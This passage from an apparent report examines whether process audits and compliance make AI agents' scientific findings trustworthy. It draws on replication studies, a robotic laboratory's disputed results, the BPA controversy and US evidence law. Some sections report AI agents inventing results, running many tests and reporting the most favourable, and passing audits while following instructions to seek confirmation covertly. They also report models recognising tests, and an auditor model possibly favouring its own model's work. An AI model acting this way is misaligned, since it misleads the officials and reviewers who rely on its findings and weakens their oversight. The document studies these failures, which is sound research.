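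They then applied two checks. The "Yes check" asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the spread of answers on the real data, *f*, with the spread on the shuffled data, *g*:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 0 if the agent never gives similar answers to the two, and 1 if its answers to them are indistinguishable. The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

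| Result | Datasets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 5 | The agent consistently answers yes, and does so because of something in the data. |
| Passed only the Yes check | 1 | The agent leans towards yes, but its answers to noise are too similar. |
| Failed both checks | 5 | The data do not support a yes. |

A dataset on Californian schools passed only the Yes check. The schools result has weaker support than the result for a dataset on mortgages, because its overlap with noise was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for mortgages. If the official judged only by the agent's average answers, which were 55.8 for schools and 53.5 for mortgages, they would trust the schools result slightly more.

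Rewolinski and colleagues emphasise that a yes is not well supported in six of the 11 datasets, although a single run could have produced one in any of them. In five of the six, the agent's average answer was no, which may well be correct, but a user who runs the agent only once might still get an unsupported yes. About five runs were enough to give a stable classification for most datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more.

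Sometimes the agent reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data, because it either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. It was also poor at judging its own reliability. A supervising agent reviewed each analysis and predicted how many of 100 similar runs would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34 on real data (1 would be perfect) and 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would be most useful.

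The study used only one agent, which is now old and may have seen the public datasets in training. One of the changes meant to be harmless swapped the column names while leaving the data in place, which could mislead a careful human too. The main problem for the dementia study is that shuffling removes confounding along with any real effect. An agent could correctly find nothing in shuffled claims and still mistake the effect of frailty for the effect of a drug in the real ones.

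### A-Lab's 41 materials

In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The laboratory then directed X-rays at each product. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and a machine-learning system compared the pattern with those expected for known and predicted compounds. A second program checked the match, with no chemist involved.

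Chemists soon objected to the identifications. In 2024 Josh Leeman and colleagues, including Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, published a critique in *PRX Energy* concluding that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the successes, the product was probably a known compound in a disordered form. A-Lab's targets were ordered, with each element occupying its own positions in the crystal. In a disordered crystal, two similar elements share positions at random. Ordering usually adds peaks to the X-ray pattern, and the critics did not find the peaks they expected. The A-Lab team accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better but maintained that the laboratory had made most of its targets.

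A process audit of A-Lab could easily have found no faults. The robots followed the recipes, the X-ray machine worked, and the software compared each pattern as its developers intended. If the critics are right, the team lacked test data that covered the intended use. Before the run, a chemist could have prepared 20 known compounds, half of them disordered, and mixed them in with the robots' samples. If the software had labelled the disordered ones as new ordered compounds, the team would have known not to trust it to tell the two apart.

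Outsiders could find the fault because the team had published the X-ray patterns and the software's fit to each one. A list of the 41 compounds and a log showing that every step had finished would have given them little to examine. Yin and colleagues suggest linking each claim of novelty to the sample, its X-ray pattern, the database entry used for comparison and the threshold for calling it new, so that a reviewer could go straight to the doubtful claims.

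The 2026 correction that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe narrowed the claim that the compounds were new. Checking novelty requires a different test from checking identification. A team could give the system compounds that are already in the literature but missing from its database, and see whether it labels them as new.

### A known-answer test for the dementia study

The agency could build a test from the insurer's own records.

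| Test | How to set it up | Right answer | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Exchange the drug labels at random among patients of similar age and health. | No difference | The agent finds patterns in noise. |
| Planted effect | In such a copy, delete every trace of dementia for one in five of the first drug's patients who developed it. | About 20% lower risk with the first drug | The agent misses or misstates a real difference. |
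| Unaffected outcomes | In the real claims, ask about conditions that neither drug should influence, such as shingles or cataracts. | No difference | The agent adjusts poorly for confounding. |
| Settled outcome | In the real claims, ask about strokes, if a trial has compared the two drugs. | Roughly the trial's result | The agent uses the wrong dates, groups or method. |

Suppose the agency makes 100 copies with no effect and the agent tests each at the usual 5% threshold. A sound agent would report about five significant differences, and more than ten only about 1% of the time. The agency could set the limit at ten. If the agent reported 30, the official would have a good reason not to sign, even if the log of the real study looked tidy.

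The unaffected outcomes are the most useful because they are subject to the same confounding as the real claims. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues applied this idea to flu vaccination in older Americans. Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated people. But they were 61% less likely to die in the months before it, when there was almost no flu to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated.

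Suppose the agent examines 40 outcomes that neither drug affects and finds a significant difference in 12, when chance alone would produce about two. If nearly all 12 favour the first drug, its users were probably healthier to begin with. If its users have, on average, a 10% lower risk of these unrelated outcomes, a reported 12% reduction in dementia could be almost entirely due to confounding.

In 2014, Martijn Schuemie and colleagues used a similar comparison to recalculate p-values from published drug safety studies. They estimated that at least 54% of the results reported as significant would not have been significant after allowing for the errors seen in negative controls.

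Even this test can miss the source of confounding that matters most. If doctors avoid the second drug in patients who seem forgetful, its users will start with better memories. That difference affects their risk of dementia but not of cataracts, so the agent could pass on all 40 outcomes and still be wrong about dementia.

### From test results to a new finding

If the agent answers all 20 test questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because an agent with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty (0.86^20). If it answers all 60 of 60 questions correctly, that upper figure falls to 5%. Both calculations assume that the new question resembles the test questions, which is the weakest part of the inference.

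Questions with known answers tend to be ones that somebody could settle, often because the effect was large or appeared quickly. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues reported in July 2026 that agents close to expert level on self-contained scientific questions still completed only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks. The agent may also remember an answer instead of working it out. If a trial of the two drugs found fewer strokes with the first one, the agent has probably read about it. The agency can check by asking the question without the claims data. If the agent still gives the trial's figure, that question can't test its analysis. Replacing the drugs' names with letters makes the answer harder to remember, though an agent may still recognise a drug from its doses and typical patients.

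Test results also go out of date. The two versions of GPT-4 that behaved in opposite ways on prime numbers were only three months apart, and users accessed both under the same name. Under FDA's draft, a change that affects a model's performance may require repeating some steps, including the tests. The agency should require in its contract that the test and the study use the same fixed version. If the developer withdraws that version before the study, the agency would have to repeat the tests, preferably with fresh questions in case the new model was trained on records of the old test.

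A system may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as people do. In a study published in 1985, Hugh Hansen and colleagues arranged for clinics to send prepared urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories as if they came from patients. The laboratories made many more mistakes on these samples than on ones they knew to be tests, and some missed every sample that contained a particular drug. The researchers concluded that the laboratories took more care when they knew somebody was checking.

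Language models can often tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. Even without cheating, an agent that recognises a test and checks its work more thoroughly than usual will get a score that overstates how well it does the real study.

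The agency could use a sealed envelope, as LIGO did. The insurer would prepare ten extracts in the same format: the real claims, six copies with no effect and three with a planted effect. It would keep a sealed list identifying each extract, and the agent would analyse all ten under the same protocol. Neither the agent nor the analyst would know which result came from the real claims until both had committed to all ten. The copies would have to be convincing. If the insurer shuffled every column separately, as Rewolinski and colleagues did, 30-year-olds would have dementia as often as 90-year-olds, and the agent would spot the fakes immediately. Exchanging drug labels only among similar patients preserves the link between age and dementia, along with most of the other patterns an agent would expect.

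## How much compliance raises the chance that a conclusion is right

If the agent in the dementia study followed a registered plan, kept a complete log and passed its known-answer tests, the official should be more confident that the first drug lowers the risk of dementia. How much more confident depends largely on how plausible the idea was to begin with and how often a well-run study of this kind gives a wrong answer, neither of which an auditor can learn from the log.

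### Prior odds, power and bias

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. A positive finding here is one that reports an effect, such as a lower risk of dementia. The formula combines four quantities:

- the prior odds, *R*: the number of true hypotheses divided by the number of false ones, among those that researchers test;
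- the power, 1 − β: the chance that a study detects an effect that exists;
- the false-positive rate, α: the chance that an unbiased study reports an effect that does not exist;
- the bias, *u*: the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance because an agent tried other analyses until one worked.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses like the one about dementia, and 200 are true and 800 are false, so *R* is 0.25. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, unbiased studies would report 160 real effects and 40 false ones, so 80% of the positive findings would be true.

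Now add a bias of 0.3. The unbiased studies missed 40 real effects, and bias turns 30% of those misses, or 12, into positive findings. It does the same to 30% of the 760 correct negatives, or 228. That gives 172 true positives and 268 false ones, and the share that is true falls to 39%. In general, counting *R* true hypotheses for each false one:

share true = *R*(1 − β + *u*β) ÷ [*R*(1 − β + *u*β) + α + *u*(1 − α)]

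If a registered plan and an honest log removed all of this bias, they would raise the share of true findings from 39% to 80%. The share would rise much less if the hypotheses were unlikely to be true, as they may be when an AI system tests thousands of associations because each test takes almost no effort. Suppose one hypothesis is true for every 50 that are false, so *R* is 0.02. Removing the same bias then raises the share from 5% to only 24%. For every 1,000 false hypotheses, the false positives drop from 335 to 50, but there are only 20 true hypotheses, of which the studies detect 16.

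A stricter threshold helps with unlikely ideas, but only alongside compliance. Suppose researchers call a result positive only if its p-value is below 0.001. With the same number of patients, the power falls from 80% to about 31%, yet about 86% of positive findings are true if there is no bias. If the bias stays at 0.3, the share is 3%, because nearly all the false positives come from the bias. (In practice, a stricter threshold would also make a favourable analysis harder to find, so the bias would probably shrink somewhat.)

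An audit can't remove all of the bias either. Ioannidis's *u* covers anything in the design, data, analysis or presentation that produces a positive result when there should be none, including confounding. If half of the 0.3 came from confounding and compliance removed the other half, the share of true findings would rise from 39% to 52% for the plausible ideas, and from 5% to 8% for the unlikely ones.

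Auditors can estimate part of *u* with known-answer tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the effect-free datasets that Gunsilius and colleagues simulated. Unbiased testing would give 5%, so *u* is (0.54 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.52. With prior odds of 0.25 and a power of 0.8, only about 29% of such an agent's positive findings would be true. An agent with a fixed plan should do much better. This estimate of *u* excludes bias from confounding, because the simulated data contained none.

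In 2007 the statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected that Ioannidis's model treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.0001 as the same evidence, and that its most pessimistic results depend on amounts of bias that Ioannidis assumed. Both points are right. The formula shows how the four quantities combine, but someone still has to determine their values.

### What a pass adds

Auditors reject some correct findings over faults that didn't matter, and they pass some wrong ones. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, accounts for both kinds of error.

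Suppose the official is 60% confident in the dementia finding before the audit, and that 90% of correct findings and 40% of wrong ones pass such an audit. Out of 100 findings like this one, 60 are correct and 54 of those pass, while 40 are wrong and 16 of those pass. So 54 of the 70 that pass are correct, and a pass raises the official's confidence to 77%. Of the 30 that fail, 6 are correct, so a failure lowers it to 20%.

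The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of correct findings ÷ pass rate of wrong ones)

The official's odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, gives odds of about 3.4, which is 77% again. The same multiplier applies whatever the official believed beforehand, but how much it changes the percentage depends on that starting belief.

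| Confidence before the audit | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 1% |
| 24% | 42% | 5% |
| 60% | 77% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% |

At these rates, failing the audit divides the odds that the conclusion is right by six, while passing slightly more than doubles them, so the audit is better grounds for refusing to sign than for signing.

Even an auditor who reads logs perfectly can't raise the multiplier very high. Suppose half of all wrong findings result from confounding or some other fault that leaves no trace in the records. Those findings will pass as often as correct ones, 90% of the time. If the auditor catches all the rest, 45% of wrong findings still pass and the multiplier is 2. In general, the multiplier can't exceed one divided by the share of wrong findings whose faults leave no trace. The official also can't multiply by 2.25 again after a second auditor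 reads the same log, because the two auditors' mistakes will probably overlap.

The multiplier also shrinks if developers learn to satisfy the auditor without getting more answers right. If 80% of wrong findings passed instead of 40%, a pass would raise confidence from 60% to only 63%.

### The missing data

The 90% and 40% are invented, because nobody has measured these rates for AI findings. To measure them, researchers would need a few hundred audited findings that somebody later settled by a direct check. These would have to include findings that failed the audit, or researchers couldn't count the correct ones it had rejected. Estimating the pass rate of wrong findings to within ten percentage points would take about 90 wrong findings, which for drugs could mean dozens of trials. The experiments on auditors' accuracy with AI logs don't provide these rates, because they counted faults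 in the work rather than false conclusions.

The closest evidence for a study like the agent's comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, the project that imitated drug trials with insurance claims. Shirley Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that 24 of its 32 imitations (75%) agreed with the trial on statistical significance. Among the 16 where the claims allowed a close copy of the trial's design, 15 agreed, compared with 9 of the other 16. All 32 had registered protocols, so registration can't explain the difference. People did this work, on questions chosen because a trial existed. The project also had no comparison group of careless studies, so it can't show how much the protocols helped.

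A cheaper substitute would be to have agents analyse simulated records with planted effects, and have auditors pass or fail each analysis without knowing which effects were planted. This would measure how often auditors pass analyses with faulty code or selective reporting. But the overall rates would depend on how much confounding the people who made the records chose to include.

### Thousands of analyses that passed, and disagreed

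Researchers have at least measured how much disagreement remains among analyses that pass an audit. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets. The questions were whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers, and whether the policy views of people who watch more television news fit their declared ideology more closely. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made the other choices itself.

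An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed. The audit was worthwhile because some agents in pilot runs couldn't open the data files and confidently reported invented results, which someone reading only the report might have believed. Among the excluded runs of the two Qwen models, the most common faults were incomplete reports and misidentified variables.

Runs that passed the audit still disagreed. On television news, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, although they all used the same data to test the same hypothesis and estimate the same quantity. Estimates with opposite signs can't both have the direction right, so at least one passing run got it wrong. On all three questions, some passing runs supported the hypothesis and others didn't, but those results don't necessarily conflict because "not supported" included inconclusive results.

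The agents worked under five instructions. One was neutral, one told the agent to doubt the hypothesis, and one told it to expect confirmation. The other two asked for the strongest defensible evidence in favour, and one of these also demanded success by any means and told the agent not to mention this in its report.

| Instruction | Share of all runs that the audit excluded |
|---|---|
| Doubt the hypothesis | 21% |
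| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect confirmation | 22% |
| Seek confirmation | 53% |
| Seek confirmation by any means | 57% |

These percentages cover all runs. Among the runs that passed the audit, agents told to seek confirmation by any means supported the hypothesis more often than agents told to doubt it, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. The gap in p-values between the instructions was wider before the audit, so the auditor removed part of the effect but not all of it.

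Agents told to seek confirmation could do so without doing anything that an auditor would fail. They removed outliers more often in the programming analyses, tended to leave out the survey weights in the television news analyses, and used less cautious estimates of uncertainty in the red card analyses. The bias is visible only across hundreds of runs or in the instruction itself.

The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models doing the analyses. That model's runs had the lowest exclusion rate, 18%, compared with 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Its runs may have been better, but the study can't rule out that the auditor was lenient towards work like its own. In fewer than 1% of the analyses, the agent's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate. The auditor did not reliably detect these errors, so the researchers corrected them with a short program. A newer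 auditor might well be stricter, but it would still have to accept choices that experts consider reasonable.

A more detailed plan reduces the spread of agents' estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to, the estimates clustered around that team's result. This agreement shows that the plan was clear enough to follow, but it doesn't show that the plan was right.

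Written AI peer review didn't settle the disagreements either. In the finance exercise with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao found that it left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. About 42% of the agents changed their measure afterwards, but they moved away from the middle of the group at least as often as towards it. The spread collapsed only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they copied them. When several agents agree, an official should therefore ask whether they had read each other's work.

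### Mapping the alternatives

If many analyses are defensible, the official could ask which choices the result depends on. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) present a tool that reads a collection of analyses and identifies where they differ. They tried it on 204 of the soccer analyses by Bertran's agents, together with scripts from 19 human teams that had studied the same data. They did not select the AI runs by whether the audit had passed them, so their results cover passing and failing runs together.

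The tool extracted 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 317 questions, such as how to treat players whose skin tone nobody had rated. Most of these questions came up in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a question pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses face it and they really split over the answer. To measure the split, they calculate an effective number of options:

effective options = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each option)

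If 80% of analyses choose one option and 20% another, the result is 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. An even split gives 2. The threshold was 1.5, and 17 questions met both conditions.

The choice most strongly associated with the verdict was how the analyst estimated uncertainty. In analyses held back for testing, the 17 pivotal choices predicted about 26% of the variation in verdicts but only about 3% of the variation in the estimated size of the effect, so even a good account of the choices leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, which is another reason for an auditor to have the code.

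The tool hides which way each option would push the result, so that a reviewer can judge whether an option is reasonable before learning whether it favours the drug.

Gao and Xiao used AI agents to reanalyze ten published papers from a management journal. One agent listed alternative analyses, and another decided which were valid before anyone had computed a result. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen papers whose files made that possible. The share of valid alternatives that still gave a significant effect in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%, and it was below a third in seven papers.

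These shares don't measure how likely the papers are to be right, because an AI agent decided what was valid and often required a stricter test than the original researchers had used, and the ten papers were not a random sample. The effects also kept their direction much more often than they stayed significant. Still, all ten papers would have passed an audit that only reran the code.

### Bisphenol A

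In a dispute outside AI, over bisphenol A (BPA), regulators treated compliance as a mark of a good method. BPA is used in hard plastics and food-can linings, and it weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By 2008 the FDA and EFSA had both judged it safe at the levels people consume. They relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies done under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, and gave little weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which reported harm at low doses.

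Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, a commentary that appeared in print in 2009, argued that GLP governs record-keeping and does not require a sensitive method. They had specific complaints:

- Two of the GLP studies gave some animals a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control and saw no effect from it. An expert panel at the US National Toxicology Program had therefore rejected both studies.
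- A study in rats, which Rochelle Tyl had directed, used a strain that responded to another synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in contraceptive pills.
- In Tyl's later study in mice, the positive control was a high dose of natural oestrogen. Since BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker, Myers and colleagues calculated that the study could not have detected its effects at the doses people encounter.
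- The prostates of the untreated mice in that study weighed over 70% more than in other laboratories, which suggested that technicians had weighed some surrounding tissue as well.

An insensitive method has low power, so its negative findings are weak evidence even if the study complies with every rule. Suppose researchers study 100 harmful chemicals and 100 harmless ones. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, they will report no harm for 20 of the harmful chemicals and 95 of the harmless ones, so 83% of the reassuring findings will be right. If the power is only 0.1, they will report no harm for 90 of the harmful chemicals and 95 of the harmless ones, and 51% of the reassuring findings will be right. A regulator who reads one of those findings will be almost as uncertain as before the study, when the chance that the chemical was harmless was 50%.

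Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, answered that the mice were sensitive enough. Tyl had chosen the dose of oestrogen that produced the widest range of effects, and earlier work in the same laboratory had found heavier uteruses at a tenth of that dose. Oestrogen also takes a larger dose to act when eaten than when injected, and people swallow BPA. The prostate weights were within the range that other laboratories had published for mice of various ages. Tyl wrote that vom Saal had recommended the dose used in the failed controls and that nobody had replicated the effect it was supposed to produce.

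Tyl also criticised the academic studies, noting that one influential report of enlarged prostates used six or seven males per group and that two larger studies had failed to reproduce the result. Tyl's own mouse study had 28 animals of each sex per group. This is a fair point about chance and selective reporting, but it doesn't address the complaint that the GLP studies didn't test for some kinds of harm, such as changes in metabolism.

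Five industry associations joined the debate. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, accepted that GLP should not be the only criterion for including a study. But they argued that it deserves extra weight, because regulators can inspect all the raw data of a GLP study, while journal reviewers usually see only a summary. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, replied that they had never disputed GLP's original purpose, which was to make fraud less likely through better records. By then the two sides agreed on what GLP does, but they still disagreed about which experiments could detect harm, a question that inspecting records could not settle.

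### One study for both sides

American government agencies then tried to settle the question through a joint research programme, CLARITY-BPA, which began in 2012. It combined a two-year rat study under GLP with experiments by 14 university teams on animals raised under the same conditions and on their tissues. The university teams had helped to shape the protocols. *Consortium-Based Science*, an early description of the programme, states that researchers would not know which dose an animal had received. The GLP study used five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, and two doses of a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control.

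This time the positive control worked, at least at its higher dose, which produced clear effects in females. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) quote the GLP team's conclusions in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*. The team concluded that below the highest dose of BPA, the statistical differences formed no consistent pattern and did not grow with the dose, and that the highest dose might have affected the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland. Badding and colleagues, who work for a consultancy and a plastics manufacturer, argue that even those effects were not harmful.

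Long-standing critics of the GLP studies drew the opposite conclusion from the same programme. In *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues (2023) point out that both the GLP study and the university experiments found changes at the lowest dose, in organs including the brain, the ovary and the heart. They also reject the demand that an effect should grow with the dose, because hormones can act differently at low and high doses. Hormones can do this, but chance also produces isolated changes at single doses when researchers test many organs. Sharing animals and hiding the doses removed several reasons to distrust the data, but researchers still did not agree on what would count as harm.

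EFSA then reversed its position. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, followed a protocol that EFSA had opened to public comment and considered academic studies alongside the GLP ones. They based the new limit on a mouse study that found more Th17 immune cells at very low doses. The limit fell by a factor of 20,000, and the average European's estimated intake was now far above it.

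Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, compare the official limits:

| Year and body | Limit per kilogram of body weight per day | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, EFSA | 50 micrograms | Body and organ weights in Tyl's rat and mouse studies |
| 2015, EFSA (temporary) | 4 micrograms | Kidney effects in Tyl's mouse study |
| 2023, EFSA | 0.0002 micrograms | Th17 cells in mice |
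| 2023, Germany's risk-assessment institute | 0.2 micrograms | Sperm counts in two rat studies |

The highest limit is 250,000 times the lowest. Tyl's mouse study contributed to both of the first two limits, so using the same compliant study did not guarantee the same limit.

Leist and colleagues, a German expert commission, consider the Th17 study an inadequate basis for a limit. Its raw data and full experimental protocols were not available, nobody had independently confirmed its result, and it was unclear whether more of these cells would make anyone ill. The European Medicines Agency also objected, arguing that CLARITY-BPA had found no such effect. Zoeller and colleagues replied that CLARITY-BPA had never counted Th17 cells. In December 2024 the European Commission sided with EFSA and banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

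The evidence doesn't show that Tyl's studies were wrong or that EFSA's new limit is right. Critics said that the GLP studies measured too little and that the academic study didn't leave enough for others to inspect. A regulator would want both problems fixed, but a GLP certificate addresses only the lack of material to inspect.

### From reproduction to replication

Rerunning the code is often the easiest part of auditing an AI finding. The newest large-scale evidence on how useful this is comes from SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Its reproduction study sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and found data for only about a quarter of them. According to the Center for Open Science, which helped run the project, about half of the claims that researchers could test reproduced precisely, and about three-quarters reproduced at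 least approximately.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. They obtained a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 29% to 75%, with a median of 49%.

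These two rates come from different samples, so they don't show how often a reproducible result also replicates. Even if 75% of one set of claims reproduced and 55% replicated, the share that did both could be anywhere from 30% to 55% of the set. Between 40% and 73% of the reproducible claims would then replicate.

A comparison between fields suggests the link between compliance and correctness may be weak. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, notes that economics did best on reproduction but had the lowest replication rate, 42.5%. Each field's sample was small, so this ranking could easily change. The pattern would make sense, though, because economists often share data and code, which helps others rerun an analysis but doesn't make its conclusion true.

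SCORE's replication rate also gives a rough value for Ioannidis's share of true findings. If nearly every true claim replicates and about 2.5% of false ones do so by luck, a 55% success rate means about 54% of the claims were true. The share would be higher if the original papers had exaggerated their effects, since the replications would then have missed more of the real effects. For example, if the replications had 80% power, about 68% of the claims were true.

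Even if the official knew exactly what share of positive findings were true, they could not tell how much an audit helps. Suppose the share is 54%, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%. This could happen if researchers had tested four false hypotheses for every true one and bias was about 0.13, in which case perfect compliance could raise the share to 80%. The same share could arise without bias if they had tested 14 false hypotheses for every true one, and compliance would then add nothing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what people tested but didn't publish, which complete logs from AI agents could in principle supply.

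### Which errors compliance affects

The table assumes that the auditor has genuine, complete records and checks every item in question, not a sample.

| Error in the dementia study | What compliance does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives a figure that the program never produced. | Excludes it | The auditor can trace each figure to an output. |
| The agent analysed a dummy table instead of the insurer's extract. | Excludes it | The hashes of the two files would differ. |
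| Someone rewrote the registered plan after seeing the result. | Excludes it | The registry keeps the dated original. |
| The agent tried many analyses and reported the best. | Makes it less likely | The log lists the attempts, but someone may have made others on a copy of the data elsewhere. |
| The program swapped the two drugs. | Makes it less likely | A reviewer may notice, but code can run perfectly and still be wrong. |
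| Clinics invented some of their bills. | Makes it less likely | Provenance checks can expose a false source, but not every false entry. |
| Chance produced a difference between equivalent drugs. | Leaves it untouched | One planned test still gives a false positive 5% of the time. |
| Doctors steered frail patients to the second drug. | Leaves it untouched | The records are accurate and the groups still differ. |
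| The planned definition of dementia misses many cases. | Leaves it untouched | The agent applied the definition as the plan required. |
| The measuring system misreads what it measures, as critics say of A-Lab. | Leaves it untouched | Every step can run as its developers intended. |
| Another defensible method would reverse the result. | Leaves it untouched | The plan fixes one method without showing that it is the right one. |
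| The idea was very unlikely from the start. | Leaves it untouched | Compliance does not change the prior odds. |

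## Whether a method can be judged apart from its conclusion

A process audit assumes that someone can judge how researchers did a study without judging what they found. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to do much the same with expert witnesses. A judge has to decide whether a jury may hear an expert, but few judges can settle the scientific question the expert will discuss.

### Daubert and Joiner

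Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious limb defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies had found that Bendectin causes birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, on the drug's chemical resemblance to other suspect substances, and on unpublished reanalyses of the human data. The lower courts rejected this evidence under a 1923 test, which required a scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field.

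In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the old test. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and relevant to the case. The Court suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. It told judges to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate".

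The separation was hard to maintain even in the same case. When the appeals court excluded the families' experts again in 1995, it criticised their methods but also examined their conclusions. The families had to show that Bendectin had probably caused these particular defects. The court took that to mean that statistical evidence had to show the drug more than doubled the risk, and none of the families' epidemiologists claimed that it did.

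The dementia finding would fail that test even if it were true. Suppose the first drug cuts the risk by 12%. Of every 100 patients who developed dementia on the second drug, about 88 would have developed it on the first drug too, so no patient could use the figure to show that the choice of drug probably caused their dementia.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court retreated from a strict separation of method and conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer after working for years with transformer fluid that contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. He argued that the PCBs had promoted the cancer. His experts cited research in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses, but these tumours were a different kind from his. They also cited four studies of people. In one, lung cancer deaths among workers at a PCB plant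 were higher than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another was of workers exposed to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.

The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony. Joiner objected that the judge had disputed their conclusions, which *Daubert* had barred judges from doing. The Supreme Court answered that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

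Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed. The experts had weighed all the evidence together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses a chemical, while the trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens had reason to call weighing the evidence a legitimate method, but that description leaves out the experts' doubtful step from infant mice with one kind of tumour to an adult electrician with another. The method looks much worse when that step is included, so whether a judge is criticising the method or the conclusion depends partly on how much detail the judge uses to describe the method.

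### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge decide the facts, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that fit the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all of these requirements. Many courts had been leaving such questions to juries.

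The amendment also changed the last requirement, which had been that the expert "reliably applied" the methods and is now that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them. This brings the rule closer to *Joiner*. For example, a fingerprint examiner may compare two prints competently and then claim to be certain of the match, which the comparison can't support. An AI agent might analyse the insurance claims exactly as planned, find less recorded dementia among users of the first drug, and write that the drug prevents dementia. A judge applying the amended rule would have to compare that claim with what the analysis can establish.

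### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on AI, but it may not apply if nobody with expertise testifies. Suppose a patient sues the maker of the second drug and calls only the technician who started the agent. The technician can confirm what the agent reported but doesn't know whether its method works.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The committee revised the text after the comment period closed in February 2026.

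| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who said the same thing | The same, but for "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Test | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out in full |
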